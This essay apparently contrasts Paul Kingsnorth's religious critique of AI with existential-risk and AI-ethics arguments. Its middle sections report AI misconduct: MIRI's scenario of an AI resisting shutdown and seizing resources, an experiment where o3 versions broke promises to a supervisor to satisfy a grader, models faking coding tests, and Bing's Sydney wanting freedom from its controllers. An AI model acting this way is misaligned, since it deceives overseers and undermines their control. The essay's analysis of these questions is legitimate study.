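# Paul Kingsnorth's spiritual critique of AI and the secular arguments about AI risk

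## Kingsnorth's case: AI as the culmination of the Machine

Paul Kingsnorth (born 1972) is an English novelist and essayist who regards artificial intelligence as the latest product of a centuries-old way of life he calls the Machine. His book *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity*, published in September 2025, collects essays from The Abbey of Misrule, the online newsletter he started in 2021. He came to the subject through environmental activism. According to John Gray's *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth* (2025), he studied history at Oxford, was arrested during protests against road-building, and worked with Greenpeace. In 2009, disappointed by green politics, he co-founded a literary movement called the Dark Mountain Project. He later moved to a smallholding in the west of Ireland. In 2021, after periods as a Zen Buddhist and a Wiccan, he was baptized in the Romanian Orthodox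 Church.

Two secular arguments compete with his. The existential-risk argument is that superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, could end human life or human control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could have become. Proponents mostly expect the loss to come through a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. The AI-ethics critique is that the main harms are present ones, such as exploitation, bias, surveillance and concentrated power, and that companies are answerable for them. Kingsnorth shares worries with both camps, but he thinks the trouble began long before AI existed.

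### A way of seeing, and what it uproots

In *Paul Kingsnorth*, an interview for the Dutch site Theologie.nl, Maartje Amelink asked Kingsnorth for a concise definition of the Machine. He started with a way of seeing that is fixed on efficiency, profit, straight lines and scientific measurement. To this he added a profit-seeking capitalist economy and, last, a network of electronic technologies that teaches people the same values from birth. Together these form the Machine, and he said the people inside it become more machine-like too. In a passage of his book that Charles Carman quotes in The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, Kingsnorth describes the Machine as "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance".

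Kingsnorth traced the Machine's history in *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, an interview with Freddie Sayers (2025) from the day of publication. Lewis Mumford, the American critic of technology, identified the Egypt of the pharaohs as the first machine society, with slaves as its moving parts. Kingsnorth accepts this and adds imperial Rome. But he thinks the decisive change came when the Scientific Revolution, the Enlightenment and the Industrial Revolution together altered how people in the West saw the world. Belief in progress replaced Christianity, and the new outlook then spread everywhere else. One of his examples is the enclosure of common land in England, which turned partly independent peasants into hired labourers.

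Kingsnorth sums up what the Machine destroys as the four Ps: people, place, prayer and the past. He told Sayers that most cultures rest on some combination of them, and that the modern world replaces them with consumerism, ideology and technology. The idea owes a lot to *The Need for Roots*, which the French philosopher Simone Weil wrote during the Second World War. Enclosure is a fairly good example, because a family that loses its common land loses a place, and often its neighbours and customs soon after.

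Aaron Labaree, in the Cleveland Review of Books' *What Moloch Wants*, replies that the "comfortable independence" of the 1700s included a good deal of malnutrition, illiteracy and death in childbirth. Kingsnorth partly concedes this, since he warned Sayers against romanticising any period. The objection seems to count against his tone more than his thesis, because peasants could be worse fed than their descendants and still have had something their descendants lack. Whether the exchange was worth it is a separate question, and Kingsnorth does not weigh the gains against the losses.

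### Where AI fits

Kingsnorth next argues that technology is not neutral. He makes this claim in "The Universal", a 2023 essay later included in the book, drawing on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. McLuhan argued in 1964 that every tool extends a human capacity: the club extends the fist, the wheel extends the legs, and electronic media extend consciousness itself. On this view, a tool changes its user as well as the world. Kingsnorth gives the example of David Black, a computer scientist who noticed in the 1980s that long hours at a computer had made his thinking more exact, but also shallower and less tolerant of ambiguity. One man's report about himself is weak evidence, but it illustrates the kind of effect Kingsnorth has in mind, which comes from ordinary use without any misuse.

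Kingsnorth told Amelink that tools, taken together, push toward replacing nature with technology and giving humans total control of the Earth, with immortality and the conquest of space to follow. He doubts that any of this will work and compares it to the Tower of Babel, but adds that towers can do a lot of damage before they fall. All of these goals involve abolishing limits. He says the political left wants to break the limits of tradition, religion and borders, while the right wants to break those of economics and ecology, and that the Machine serves both.

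A tendency cannot have a goal the way a person can. On a charitable reading, Kingsnorth means that millions of separate choices by people who prize efficiency and control add up to a direction. That reading is enough for this part of his argument, though he sometimes claims more.

Kingsnorth sees AI as the next stage of the same process, inseparable from the electricity grid, the internet and the smartphone. He told Amelink that it also differs from the printing press or the steam train because it can talk, it seems conscious, it has persuaded a teenager to commit suicide, and its designers openly intend to create a new species of intelligence. He believes this intention is an old one. His essay from *Against the Machine*, which the Christian magazine *Touchstone* reprinted under the book's title in late 2026, opens with the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 announced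 the "imminent creation" of entities more intelligent than humans.

If the Machine is a programme of replacing given things with made ones, AI could be its culmination. Earlier technologies replaced muscle power and overcame distance and darkness. A made mind would replace the human mind, which invented those technologies.

### The secular warnings inside "The Universal"

"The Universal" relies heavily on secular material, even though it warns readers early on that things will get supernatural. It opens with a chatbot's outburst to a journalist and an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. It then follows a talk given to technology people in San Francisco by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology. Harris and Raskin compared AI to contact with alien life. They called social media "first contact", which they said humanity lost, and described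 the new chatbots as second contact. They said these chatbots acquire abilities that nobody planned. Harris added that AIs, unlike nuclear weapons, make stronger versions of themselves.

Kingsnorth bases the next step of his argument on a statistic from the same talk, that over half of the people developing AI believe there is at least a 10% chance it will lead to human extinction. He asks why anybody would build such a thing.

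The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). That summer, AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In the main question, the group asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%. A quarter of respondents gave it zero, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

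AI Impacts also asked some respondents one of two more pointed questions. The first was how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. The median answer was 5%. The second was how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered said 10% or more, which is presumably the source of the claim in the talk. It is odd that the second median is higher, because the second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise between two random groups, or may reflect the familiar tendency to find a more detailed story more likely.

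Kingsnorth's version is therefore too broad. The respondents had published conference papers and did not necessarily work at AI companies. "Over half" is accurate for at most one question, which went to only some of them and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

AI Impacts repeated the exercise in October 2023, surveying 2,778 authors from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the first of the two pointed questions, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. This is still the newest comparable result. AI Impacts promised figures from a 2024 round "soon" in its *FAQ*,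 but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 survey as its human benchmark. Worried researchers might have been keener to reply, but the *FAQ* offers decent evidence against this, since respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of such machines gave the same 5% median.

Even when narrowed, Kingsnorth's point mostly holds. Many people in the field think their work could end in catastrophe, including some at the leading companies. In September 2026, CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, after a colleague of the researcher had resigned over similar concerns.

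But the survey also provides an ordinary answer to his question. On average, the 2022 respondents gave a 50% chance to the two good outcomes combined and 31% to the two bad ones. Someone who believes those odds has a reason to carry on, though it may be a reckless one given what is at stake for everyone else.

### Creating or summoning

Kingsnorth finds the mundane answer too shallow, and cites the journalist Ezra Klein in support. Klein had asked AI developers why they continued if they thought calamity so possible. He wrote that many of them feel a responsibility to "usher this new form of intelligence into the world". To usher is to show someone in, so Kingsnorth asks who is coming and from where.

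But the verb is Klein's, and he was characterising many conversations, not quoting one. Kingsnorth later told Amelink that the phrase was a quotation from a number of developers. He also makes the wording stronger as he repeats it. Klein's "form of intelligence" has become "a new consciousness" by the end of "The Universal", and "this new being" in the interview with Sayers. Because Kingsnorth's argument depends on one word of the sentence, he should have been more careful with the rest of it.

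Kingsnorth has better evidence in what builders and enthusiasts have said. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur and transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death), says that "we are making God". Asked whether God exists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered "Not yet." Kingsnorth proposes taking such people at their word. He then brings in Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian occultist who taught in 1919 that a cold, calculating and wholly material being called Ahriman would one day take physical form. Kingsnorth's account of the prophecy puts this at roughly the present day. Black, whose thinking the computer had changed, argued in a 1986 paper that networked computers would be Ahriman's body. Kingsnorth says he does not accept Steiner's theology, but he keeps Ahriman as a personification of the age and concludes that these machines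 are "not just machines" but a body whose mind is still developing.

Kingsnorth therefore asked the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, in a line Labaree quotes, "Are we creating these things or are we summoning them?"

Kingsnorth asserts some of these claims and only suspects others. When Sayers read the "not just machines" passage back to him, he said he would stand by it. He asserts, as a Christian, that external forces of evil exist. In a February 2022 conversation published by Mere Orthodoxy (2023), he went further and called technology "quite demonic", in a literal sense. By 2025 he was more careful. He told Amelink that the idea that something is being let in was "not so much an idea as a suspicion". He told Sayers that he was "not trying to prove anything" and did not know whether the mind was the Antichrist, something demonic, or something humans can create.

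Kingsnorth is not sure that humans can create a mind. If they cannot, and a mind nevertheless appears in the machines, it must have come from elsewhere. This argument is valid, and it is probably the best one available for the idea that AI is summoned. Its weak point is the premise that a mind appears in the machines, because elsewhere he says only that AI *seems* conscious, and a machine with no mind could also seem conscious.

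In a second argument, quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness*, Kingsnorth reasons that if one takes the Christian worldview seriously, and so believes in a demonic realm that tries to draw people away from God, one should expect it to work through technology, since technology is the best way to get people's attention. This may seem quite reasonable to someone who accepts that worldview, but it gives no one else a reason to accept it.

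### What could count against it

One of Kingsnorth's two tests comes from the Gospels: you will know a tree by its fruit. He told Amelink that the fruits he saw in AI and transhumanism were ecological destruction, political division and cultural fragmentation. The test could, at least in principle, go against him if AI brought harmony or ecological healing. But it can't show that a demon is responsible rather than a bad business model, because greed would bear the same fruit. Labaree thinks that convenience, greed and "simian shortsightedness" explain the whole thing, and that the real horror is that nobody is behind it.

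The other test comes from September 2025, when Kingsnorth told Sayers to watch the next five years. He said that either AI would turn out to be a bubble and everyone had made a fuss about nothing, or the world would move into "very uncharted territory". If the bubble burst, that would count against him. The opposite result would show that AI matters enormously, but people who worry about misaligned superintelligence already predict that without relying on Steiner.

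Engineers' religious talk is flawed evidence for the same reason. The Immanent Frame (2026), a forum for scholarship on religion, traces it to the Californian counterculture that gave rise to Silicon Valley and mixed engineering with spiritual seeking. Kingsnorth gave Amelink a similar explanation, calling the theology of the Machine a recharged Christian eschatology with humanity in God's place. If engineers talk about building God because of the culture they inherited, their talk is not evidence that any spiritual being is responding to them.

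Kingsnorth could reply that greed and demonic influence are compatible explanations, since in Christian teaching evil works through greed and pride. That is a fair reply, but it means that no observation about the builders' motives could count against his claim. The claim remains a way of interpreting events for people who already share his faith, which is roughly the status he gives it when he calls it an intuition.

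### Whether the rest stands without it

The earlier steps do not involve spirits. A reader who believes in nothing supernatural can accept that a certain way of seeing, combined with capitalism and electronic networks, dissolves the four Ps, and that AI extends this process into the mind. Such a reader can even keep prayer on the list as a social fact, a shared sense that some things are sacred.

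Labaree disagrees. He argues that, in secular terms, "the Machine" is too broad to mean anything, since it includes internet shopping, transgender identity, the enclosure of the commons and the scientific method. In his view, only Satan could inspire all of those, so the book makes no sense without its religion. Carman objects more mildly that if a drive for ambition and control is the sign of the Machine, it is hard to say who is free of it. He also notes that McGilchrist, the psychiatrist from whom Kingsnorth borrows the idea of a "left-brained" culture, warmly defends reason and systematic thought, while Kingsnorth never settles whether reason belongs to the Machine.

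Kingsnorth's best answer is that the Machine removes limits. Online shopping removes the limit of distance, enclosure removed the limits that custom had set on landowners, and in his view transgender identity denies a limit set by the body. The scientific method fits badly because it limits what people may believe. It would have to belong under the other heading, as part of the way of seeing. A concept that covers anything under either heading is very broad but not empty, and Labaree himself writes a few paragraphs later that "we all understand that there's a Machine". But if nearly everything modern is the Machine, calling AI its culmination conveys little about AI in particular. Kingsnorth would do better to make the narrower claim that a society that prizes measurement and control, and pays well for them, will build AI for those ends. One could check that by looking at what companies build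 and what customers buy.

In *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, Charles Repp argues that Kingsnorth is inconsistent. According to Repp, Kingsnorth rails against cars but lavishes praise on his own Volkswagen bus. He treats the Machine as distinctly modern but also finds it in ancient Egypt. He laments the worship of individualism and misses a powerful monarchy, yet warns of totalitarianism. Repp thinks such tensions could be resolved, but objects that Kingsnorth doesn't seem to notice them.

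He has answers to some of these objections. He has never claimed purity, and "The Universal" admits the oddity of attacking the internet on the internet. He told Sayers that Egypt was an early, local case of something that later became general. When Amelink told him that he sounded by turns like a Trump supporter, an eco-activist and a Marxist, he said that the puzzle disappears if you sort positions by their attitude to limits instead of by left and right. That answer explains his politics but doesn't resolve the objection about the monarchy, which concentrated power in just the way he fears.

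Repp's more serious criticism is that the book offers no clear alternative. Kingsnorth recommends a "moral economy" of local, human-scale communities without saying when or where one existed. He distrusts the demand for a grand solution and instead proposes technological asceticism, the personal practice of limiting or refusing technologies as a spiritual discipline. But Repp was asking for only an example. Kingsnorth had given one in the 2022 conversation with Mere Orthodoxy, when he said that if anybody has got it right, it is the Amish, though he added that he was no expert on them.

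## The secular cases: existential risk and AI ethics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a worse outcome than Kingsnorth does, and their argument doesn't rely on spirits or a theory of modern culture. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence will by default kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Their argument has four steps and depends on each of them.

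### From training to takeover

MIRI's *The Problem* starts from the stated goal of the leading AI companies, which is to build AI that can do anything a human can. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. AI that is good at AI research could also speed up its own improvement.

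Yudkowsky and Soares next claim that training does not give an AI the goals its developers intend. A model begins as billions of random numbers, which an automated process repeatedly adjusts to make good outputs more likely. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to growing a plant without knowing much about its DNA. The process selects for behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In the book's online supplement on why an AI's aims might depart from its training, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might have come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different outcomes if the AI became much more capable. Their favourite precedent is evolution, which "trained"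 humans to reproduce. Most men still aren't interested in donating to sperm banks, even though doing so could give them hundreds of offspring.

MIRI illustrates the problem with an old story in which summoning a demon doesn't guarantee that it will obey. MIRI uses the demon only as a metaphor for disobedience.

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board, replanning around every obstacle, though it wants nothing in the human sense. For almost any goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources. A capable system with an unintended goal would therefore be dangerous, and not just useless, because it could improve its chances by stopping people from switching it off or retraining it,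 and by taking energy and materials that people need. It could do this without malice, just as people clear orangutans' forests for the land even though most people wish orangutans well.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require machines to be conscious either. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they guess that superintelligence will not be conscious, and add that nothing in their argument depends on the guess.

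Finally, MIRI argues that a capable enough system would win. It suggests picturing at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans. They would do about two hundred years of thinking a week, although experiments would slow them down. Such a system could act in the physical world by paying people, blackmailing them or breaking into the computers that run infrastructure. Nobody can predict how it would win, but nobody can predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish either, and it still beats every human. The comparison slightly favors the argument, since chess players start with equal armies and an AI starts with none. MIRI's answer is that companies will give an AI access to the world because it is no use to them otherwise.

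Engineers could test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and those methods would then have to work the first time on a system that could. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

Many people who accept this argument in outline think that number is far too high. One of them, Clara Collier, says in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that the near-certainty depends on a "fast takeoff", a jump from subhuman to superhuman ability so sharp that lessons from weaker systems stop applying. The book gives the idea two sentences. Yudkowsky has replied that his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff, but Collier seems right that the near-certainty depends on one. If several AIs improve over years, people will have more than one chance to catch one misbehaving. A review in Lawfare likewise calls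 the thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is less certain but still worried. In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

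### A test of what training installs

Researchers can check that worry on existing systems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, report an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. Ordinarily nobody can tell, because the grader mostly rewards what the developers intend, so the team made the two conflict.

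Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then received a coding task that it could not complete without a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

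The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that late in training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The team also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. So the later versions had not simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents.

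This is good evidence that rewarding high scores can produce a system that pursues high scores, even against its developers' wishes. But the evidence comes from one run of one model on fairly short tasks, and the model had not received the safety training that commercial products get. Pursuing high scores is also very different from pursuing the planet's resources. The result fits slightly poorly with Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that AI will develop motives nobody could foresee, because researchers had predicted this one for years.

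### Is the argument falsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no evidence could count against the book's thesis. The three co-founded Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away any chatbot's friendliness as role-play. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings in home-made cookies may be plotting to poison everyone.

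Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can only change genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent directly adjusts all the numbers that produce a model's behaviour. This looks to them more like upbringing. A child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They conclude that the book is closer to theology than to science. Kingsnorth would mind that charge less, since his own critique is spiritual.

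A reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter answered that logical arguments also count, since some dangerous behaviour may not appear until a system is capable enough to benefit from it. Another said that an AI's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be bad enough. The second point is useful because Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on the fact that misbehaving chatbots behave like bad people, and that resemblance is not very reassuring.

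Yudkowsky and Soares answer the cookie example in another supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* Companies train a chatbot repeatedly until it sounds friendly, so its friendly talk reveals little about what drives it. The colleague had no such training. This also helps explain why they give more weight to bad behaviour, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet faking coding tests. Behaviour that persists despite heavy training against it is more informative than behaviour the training was meant to produce.

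Still, the book says that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however developers train it, and it is hard to think of anything a present-day system could do to make Yudkowsky and Soares withdraw that claim. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts the claim for a different reason. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he notes that models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, and so plausibly pick up human-like concepts of honesty and harm. MIRI would point out that having the concept of honesty is not the same as caring about it. The broader existential-risk argument is easier to test. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues would have counted against it if the grader's influence had stayed flat or shrunk as training continued.

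### The case against the companies

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think this dispute is about the wrong thing. In *The AI Con* (2025) they treat "AI" as a marketing term for various automation techniques, and describe language models as machines for extruding synthetic text. The description goes back to a 2021 paper in which Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others called such models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together from statistical patterns without reference to meaning. Bender and Hanna care about the harms that companies' choices are already causing particular people, and they hold the people who make those choices responsible. Companies take artists' and writers' work without asking, pay data workers badly to sort disturbing material, and sell cheap imitations of doctors and teachers to people who can't afford real ones.

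In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blame the drive to build general AI on seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They also make an engineering objection that does not depend on this history. They argue that nobody can properly test whether a system is safe without knowing what it is for, and that a system meant to do everything has no specified use. They would rather engineers built narrow systems with defined uses.

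Public Seminar (2026) similarly claims that longtermism emerged from conversations among AI researchers and not only from Oxford philosophy. Yudkowsky's career fits this history. According to Collier, in 2000 he founded the institute that became MIRI in order to build a superintelligence, and only later set about preventing one. This shared origin helps explain why people who build AI and people who worry about it sound so alike, but it doesn't show that the worried are wrong.

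The critics argue that fear of AI helps the companies that sell it because fear, like hope, advertises the technology's power. A system that might end the world sounds extraordinary, which appeals to investors. They say that describing a chatbot as "deciding" or "wanting" something also shifts blame away from the people who built and sold it. The 2023 open letter that Kingsnorth cites called for a pause. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the parrots paper replied that the letter fed the hype and distracted from harms that companies were already causing. They would presumably say the same of Kingsnorth, who takes engineers at their word when they talk of building God.

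In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow calls a human helped by a machine a "centaur" and a human who has to help the machine a "reverse centaur". His reverse centaurs include a warehouse worker keeping up with an algorithm's pace and a junior employee whose real job is to take the blame when the software fails. Doctorow thinks technology companies need a story of endless growth to support their share prices, and that predictions of unstoppable AI, including predictions of catastrophe, provide it. He also thinks more computing power will no more produce superintelligence than a horse will "foal a locomotive".

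People in AI safety reply that Doctorow treats a motive for making a claim as evidence that the claim is false. He also assumes that superintelligence would have to be conscious, but a virus can kill people without being conscious. Reverse centaurs should worry both camps, because institutions whose staff have lost their skills will be worse at controlling more capable systems.

That reply is logically sound. The marketing theory also fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly. Collier reports that they want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 chips without international monitoring, and no AI company stands to gain from that. "Parrot" is also harder to defend now that models solve advanced mathematics problems. But the AI-ethics critique doesn't depend on machines being stupid. A company can exploit its data workers however capable its model is, and a court or a trade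 union can act on that without deciding which forecasts about AI are right. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport combines the two subjects another way, by blaming present harms on laboratories' reckless pursuit of superintelligence.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the camps in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They agree with the existential-risk side that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to determine how quickly AI has effects, and they want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable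 answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, the comparison with chess is much weaker, because running the world, unlike chess, has no clear score. But breaking into a computer also has a checkable result, so a system could be dangerous well before it was good at everything.

### The Sydney transcript, read three ways

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, spent two hours typing to a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. His New York Times article *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* describes how the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love "out of nowhere" and urged him to leave his wife. Kingsnorth quotes its answer when Roose asked what it would do without any rules. It said it was tired of the Bing team controlling it and wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and it added an emoji of a purple face with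 devil horns.

Kingsnorth has stated his own reading: the transcript gives the overwhelming impression of "some being struggling to be born".

MIRI cites the chatbot Sydney as a case where the public saw the disorder beneath an AI's polished behaviour. It attributes this to training that changed the chatbot's surface behaviour without deeply instilling the goals its makers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares list one of Sydney's declarations of love among their signs that AIs have inhuman psychologies. Collier finds this odd because acting like a jealous ex-girlfriend is recognisably human.

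The AI-ethics reading applies Bender and Hanna's general position on language models, which implies that Sydney wanted nothing. Human writing is full of lovesick machines and machines that long to escape, and Roose had invited that kind of scene by asking Sydney about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. AI Incident Database's *Improv AI* makes this part of the argument explicitly. It compares the chatbot to an improvising actor who accepts and builds on whatever a partner suggests, and notes that Microsoft had also given it instructions that Roose could not see. The critics would add that Microsoft was hurrying to beat Google and released the chatbot anyway.

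Some evidence could distinguish between these readings. If Sydney was imitating, the same model should stop saying it wants freedom when asked to speak as a contented librarian, and a model that had never read stories about rebellious machines should rarely talk like one. If Sydney had aims of its own, it should raise them in unrelated conversations and give something up to pursue them. A transcript can't show that. An experiment like the one by Højmark and colleagues comes closer, because it changes a model's belief and then checks whether its behaviour changes too. Microsoft said at the time that long chats could confuse the model and that it tended to mirror the tone of the questions. That supports the imitation reading, though Microsoft had an obvious interest in saying so. Microsoft's internal test records would show whether the release was careless. None of these results would rule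 out Kingsnorth's reading, since a spirit could presumably speak through a text predictor too.

The secular readings overlap, because a system's imitation of text can also be behaviour that its makers did not intend. They differ over what the later improvement shows. Collier points out that hostility like Sydney's had become extremely rare by 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. If Sydney was only a badly supervised product, better supervision has largely solved the problem. But the improvement is weaker evidence of a solution if training mostly teaches a system what its graders like, because a system optimised for high grades would also stop declaring its love once graders began to mark it down for doing so.

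## What would be lost if AI worked as intended

Suppose engineers solve alignment, and a superintelligence arrives that does what people ask. Within a few years it ends disease, the need to work and perhaps death. Many people who make the existential-risk argument badly want this future, and they fear misalignment partly because it would prevent it. Kingsnorth thinks this future would itself be a catastrophe, because it would complete the Machine.

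In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives one of the fuller descriptions of AI working as intended. He guesses that powerful AI could fit the next fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five to ten. He hopes that today's children will grow up to think of every disease the way people now think of scurvy or bubonic plague, and that with luck they will live as long as they want.

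Kingsnorth's objection to AI would stand even if its builders succeeded. He told Amelink that if they get their way "we won't be dying for much longer", and asked whether people would remain human.

### Wayland's offer

Kingsnorth had already explored this case in fiction. His novel *Alexandria*, published in the United States in 2020, is set about a thousand years from now, after the seas have risen sixty metres. Nearly everyone has uploaded their mind to a computer and left their body behind, but a small band in the flooded fens of eastern England refuses. Wayland, apparently a vast superintelligent AI, considers it compassionate to remove humanity from the Earth. According to Kingsnorth's early 2026 essay *Writers Against AI*, Wayland reasons that human bodies bring war, murder and ecological destruction, while minds without bodies could live forever and never suffer.

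An emissary brings the offer to the holdouts. The interviewer in The American Conservative's *Paul Kingsnorth's Alexandria* said the offer makes a lot of sense to anyone who sees bodily suffering as a curse. Kingsnorth said he had wanted to debate whether a worthy life needs faith, partly to make up his own mind, and had given his characters both sides of the argument.

Whether Wayland is misaligned depends on what its makers wanted. If they told it to protect the planet and never imagined that it would do so by removing all the people, Wayland is a clear case of misalignment that Yudkowsky and Soares could use as an example. If they wanted everyone to escape suffering and death, Wayland is doing what they intended. The people in the fens neither made Wayland nor use it, so their wishes don't count under the usual definition of alignment. A stricter definition would require a system to respect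 everyone it affects. Wayland might meet even that requirement if it only persuades people, though consent is worth less when the persuader is far cleverer than the person being persuaded.

People might not survive the move to the digital paradise. If uploading only copies a mind, the original person dies. If the copies feel nothing, Wayland has killed everyone, and an atheist can call that a catastrophe. The harder case is if uploading works, and people wake up happy with their memories intact. Kingsnorth would still object. In the same interview, he called the remaking of the human body into a new species "the final frontier in our war against life and against limits".

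### Catastrophe without extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the idea of existential risk, never limited it to extinction. His definition in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for "desirable future development". He sorts such catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve:

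- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

A comfortable but meaningless future could only fit one of Bostrom's categories of existential risk, "flawed realisation". One of his examples is a world where machines without consciousness replace people, leaving enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. A world of happy people with nothing worth doing is a less clear case, because his definition of existential risk depends on the word "desirable" and he leaves open what is desirable. Kingsnorth could therefore adopt the definition as it stands and say that a humanity without bodies, death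 or God has permanently lost what made its future worth wanting. His opponents couldn't refute this by citing the definition and would have to argue with him about value.

But Bostrom also lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction, which is awkward for Kingsnorth. A humanity that settled for good into small communities and turned down advanced technology would fit that category. The future Kingsnorth hopes for is therefore roughly a catastrophe by Bostrom's standards, and the reverse is also true. They could still agree on a long pause, because even a pause of several centuries isn't permanent.

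### Purpose in a solved world

Bostrom has since written a book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), about what happens if things go right. In most earlier utopias, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls "shallow", people still fall ill and die but get good free health care. Bostrom instead considers a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and human nature is fully malleable. His website calls the challenge "philosophical and spiritual", a description Kingsnorth could also have used.

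Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom considers the loss of paid work a fairly superficial problem, because people could learn to live for friendship, art, sport, nature and spirituality. Bostrom is more troubled by what he calls deep redundancy, where even efforts at self-improvement lose their point. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition a sleeping body, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge into the brain.

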